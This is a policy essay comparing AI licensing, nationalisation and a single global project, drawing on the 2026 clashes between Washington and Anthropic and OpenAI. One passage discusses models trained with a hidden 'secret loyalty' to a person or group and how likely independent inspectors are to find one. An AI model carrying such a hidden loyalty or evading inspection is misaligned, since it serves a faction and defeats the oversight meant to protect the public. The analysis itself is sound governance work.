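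The critic is mostly concerned with who sets the pace of AI development, and Davidson with who holds the systems. Control of AI consists of five powers, which different people can hold. In the table, "nationalisation" means that a government takes over and merges its country's frontier developers.

| Power | Light rules | Licensing | Nationalisation | Global project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To forbid a model | Almost nobody | Regulator, subject to the courts | Government | Member states, by vote |
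| To inspect it | Developers and the auditors they hire | Regulator and independent evaluators | Government, and anyone it admits | Project's inspectors and member states |
| To direct the research | Developers | Developers, within the licence conditions | Government | Project's director, under the members |
| To own it | Shareholders | Shareholders | Government | Member states jointly |
| To use the most capable systems | Developers first, then customers | Developers first, then customers | Government first, then anyone it chooses | Project first, then others on agreed terms |

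Licensing gives the state the first two powers and leaves the other three with several companies, while nationalisation gives one government all five. Proposals for regulation also differ over how much power the state should get. The evaluator that OpenAI proposed in June could not block a release, whereas the government could under Anthropic's plan (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

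The powers partly overlap. An official who can refuse a model can direct a company's research by refusing until the company trains the model the way the official wants. Inspectors who receive a model weeks before the public could pass it to colleagues who want to use it. A licensing law therefore has to prevent the powers to inspect and refuse models from growing into the other powers.

### How one project gathers power

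In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power in several ways. It would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no competitors with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to show that its systems served society and not just the people who built them.

The public would probably also get less access to advanced AI under a single project. Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a competitor.

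This drawback is closely tied to the main benefit of a merger. In the earlier example, merging two American companies lengthened the leader's head start from one month to six. That left more time for safety work, but whoever ran the merged project would alone hold the most capable system for all six months. A rule that delayed both companies would gain almost as much time and leave two holders. The rule would have to cover internal use, because otherwise a company could use a model privately while it waited for permission to sell it, and so pull further ahead of the public.

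A single project would also have closer ties with the executive. Because there is only one president, with limited time, Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to work more closely with one project than it could with five. The project would gain government resources beyond AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

They think a single project would raise the risk of a coup. Anyone seizing power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Someone who controlled AI systems that could do the work of those soldiers and officials would need fewer people. A single project could also train a model with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, and there would be fewer outside experts to discover it.

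Some invented numbers show how much those experts might matter. Suppose a team of evaluators with full access to a model has a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty. If five such teams worked independently, the chance that at least one found it would be 83%. But rival companies don't have full access, and neither did the one team that failed in Marks and colleagues' experiment. If four rivals, each with a 5% chance, were added to one team with full access, the total would rise from 30% to only 43%.

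The number of independent inspectors with full access probably matters more than the number of developers. A single project could in principle admit five teams of inspectors, but the people running the project, or the government behind it, would decide whether the inspectors got in and what they could say in public.

Having several developers also creates more opportunities for someone to install a secret loyalty. If each of five developers had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. But a plotter who controlled one of five comparable systems would face four others, and so would find it harder to seize power than someone who controlled the only one.

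### Are competitive checks harder to undo?

A carefully designed project could limit its own power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, publishing its risk analyses, and accepting a ban on lobbying politicians or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would be enough, and ask what would stop the project from ignoring these checks once it had become very powerful. A company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive, but the project's checks would be a matter of policy, which it could abandon more easily.

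American export policy is good evidence that governments change such rules quickly. The Biden administration added model weights to the list of controlled exports. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025 because it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Thirteen months later, the same administration barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models.

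Both of those were executive decisions, and laws tend to last longer. The Price-Anderson Act, for example, has lasted since 1957. A project's limits would be harder to change if they were written into a statute and enforced by courts than if they relied on its director's promises.

Competition depends on policy too. A regulator could end it by licensing only one developer, and a government could nationalise the companies. Competition can also disappear without a change in the law, as it did among American makers of large airliners when Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, one developer might pull so far ahead that the others no longer restrain it.

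Hadshar and Davidson's claim is still mostly right, because it is hard to end competition quietly. The companies have money and lawyers, and their customers would notice, while a single project could weaken an internal check without anyone outside knowing. A licensing law could protect this advantage by requiring a vote in Congress before the regulator took any step that left only one developer.

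### A few companies are a narrow group too

Licensing would not spread power very widely. If five companies held the only licences, a few unelected executives would control the most capable systems in the country. The companies might agree to keep their best models for themselves, or to lobby the government for the same favours.

Regulation could make it easier for AI companies to collude. They would send people to the same committees, work with the same evaluators and learn more about one another's plans. A shared limit on the pace of development would also remove some of the pressure to sell their products. Any antitrust exemption for safety work should therefore be narrow, and competition authorities should keep their power to investigate licensed developers.

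The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent test of whether separate companies restrain a government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses, and it refused.

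Hegseth then declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The penalty was heavy, but it did not make Anthropic supply the model on the Pentagon's terms. A national project would have had no separate company to refuse. Still, Anthropic's refusal was only a limited restraint on the Pentagon, which could look for another supplier with fewer objections.

The Pentagon also has a reasonable case. An appeals court judge thought it "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). People who worry about unaccountable power should also worry about a company that could disable part of an elected government's defences.

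### What can go wrong with licensing

A licensing authority may come to serve the companies it regulates. Adam Thierer makes this point with the history of American airlines in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In 40 years it never let a new company join the major national airlines. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter put in charge of the board, concluded that the only solution was to abolish it.

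Kahn explained in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance depends on the existing companies to deliver it, so it gradually comes to see their interests as the public's. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to this, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

Licensing also makes entry harder. If compliance cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.1%. The thresholds in Anthropic's proposal would exempt the smallest companies, but a growing challenger would have to pay the full cost just as it started to compete with the leaders.

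The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of promoting fears that "conveniently crush his competition". His motives are hard to know, but the first models the US government blocked were his own company's, two days after he called for a power to block models. The companies' role in writing the standards is a better reason for concern. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, after that dispute, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks. The companies know the subject well, but they could choose a method that suited their own models.

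Officials might also use licences to punish critics. Thierer says Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about the president. A great many people ask AI models about politics, so a government would have an even stronger motive to influence the models.

Thierer argues more broadly that markets reveal which ideas work, and that officials who choose among companies will favour the well connected. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is persuasive for most of the industry, but a tax or a general rule seems unlikely to stop the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. His evidence is more useful for deciding how to limit a licensing authority than for arguing against having one.

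### How Washington used its power in 2026

The 12 June order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a confidential letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses such letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented and says it was unclear why the department singled out Anthropic.

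The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter applied to all foreign nationals but cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. The department also had to treat answering a question over the internet as an export, though users never receive the model's weights and export rules had not traditionally covered access to online software. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the restrictions a week later.

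In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal theory plausible but calls the letter "standardless". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Officials said they acted only because the company refused to fix a serious flaw or withdraw the model.

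Later events make a pure vendetta against Anthropic less likely. Within two weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which officials thought comparable to Anthropic's models. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that the government was approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the norm.

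The government then appears to have begun choosing who could use new models first. In July, CNBC reported that companies needed government approval to join the programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI shared their cybersecurity models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A White House official denied that the administration was approving releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). If CNBC's sources were right, the government's power to forbid had become a power to decide who uses the most capable systems, without any change in the law.

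Government requests can be hard to refuse even when they have no legal force. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at will. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

The two disputes support Davidson's distinction. The government could get Anthropic's models switched off within hours, but months of pressure did not make the company allow uses it had ruled out. That might change if the government tried to compel the company under the Defense Production Act.

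Some companies have started to see clear rules as the safer option. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes people in the industry "yearning" for the kind of regulation they opposed under President Biden. Companies had faced something like licensing without a licensing law or known criteria.

### Should the state own the developers?

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public take a 50% stake in those companies. He argued that a technology that will change everyone's life should not belong to a few people. Trump administration officials were also discussing stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) objected that the companies were burning tens of billions of dollars a year, so buying a stake would be a bailout.

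In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) describes a broader argument from the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett. They argue that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, which states control everywhere, and that private owners could turn their wealth into political power. They also argue that the public deserves some of the profit because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data.

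Others on the left disagree about the remedy. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) proposes going further than Sanders, while Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a weapon for cheapening labour, whoever owns it. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) shared the worry about concentrated power but rejected the 50% stake. By August, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they favoured taking over the two companies if investors abandoned them.

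If one owner held half of every company, the companies would remain separate, so this would not create a single project. It might slow the race a little, because the owner would gain nothing when one company took business from another and so would have less reason to hurry them. But the owner would gain from high prices and from keeping new competitors out.

Michael Bloomberg raised a similar objection, warning that a stake would turn the government from a regulator into an investor with a profit motive and lead to "cronyism" (Fortune, 2026). An official who blocked a model would reduce the value of the government's own shares.

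Tech Policy Press replies that a limited stake need not mean the government runs the companies. But Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Government ownership can quickly lead to government control, even though the two are formally separate.

Khanna prefers that the state regulate AI developers rather than own them. He thinks the arguments for public control are strongest for the most capable models and barely apply to the thousands of companies that build products on them. He expects nationalised developers to produce safer AI that is also slower and less capable, which some advocates of a single project would welcome. For people who mainly fear concentrated power, regulation is the better choice, as long as the state doesn't also own a developer.

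### Limiting the regulator

David Sacks warned conservatives that a future Democratic administration would use any new powers over AI against them, according to The Next Web (2026). The same concern applies to a licensing law written by either party, so legislators should give the regulator only the powers they would trust their opponents to hold.

The law should list the dangers that justify a refusal and require the regulator to publish its criteria. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The regulator could still keep individual test questions secret. The law should also require it to treat models with the same test results alike, which would make it much harder to single out one company.

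The list should exclude political opinions. According to Latham & Watkins, the administration's own policy framework asks Congress to stop the federal government from coercing companies to change content for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give people a remedy if it does.

Companies need a quick way to challenge a refusal in court, but this helps little if the statute is vague. In August, a California judge found that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel action under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. It ruled about three weeks after the Pentagon's original deadline for removing Claude.

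Several inspectors are harder to pressure than one. If each independently had a 20% chance of giving in to a politician who wanted a model blocked (another invented figure), a majority of three would give in about 10% of the time. But if the politician could dismiss all three, they might give in together, and the extra inspectors would add no protection. The inspectors should therefore have fixed terms and different employers.

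Emergency orders should expire. The Center for American Progress wants the executive to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overrule the restriction. For example, an order might lapse after 30 days unless the regulator had published its findings and a judge had confirmed that evidence supported them. If officials were slow, this could lift the restrictions on a dangerous model, so the judge should be able to extend the order while evidence was still coming in.

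The officials who license models should not also buy them. A company that needed the Pentagon's approval to release a model would find it hard to refuse the Pentagon's terms for using it. An agency outside the armed forces and the intelligence services could license models instead and consult their experts. It would still need classified evidence, though, and those services would control much of what it saw.
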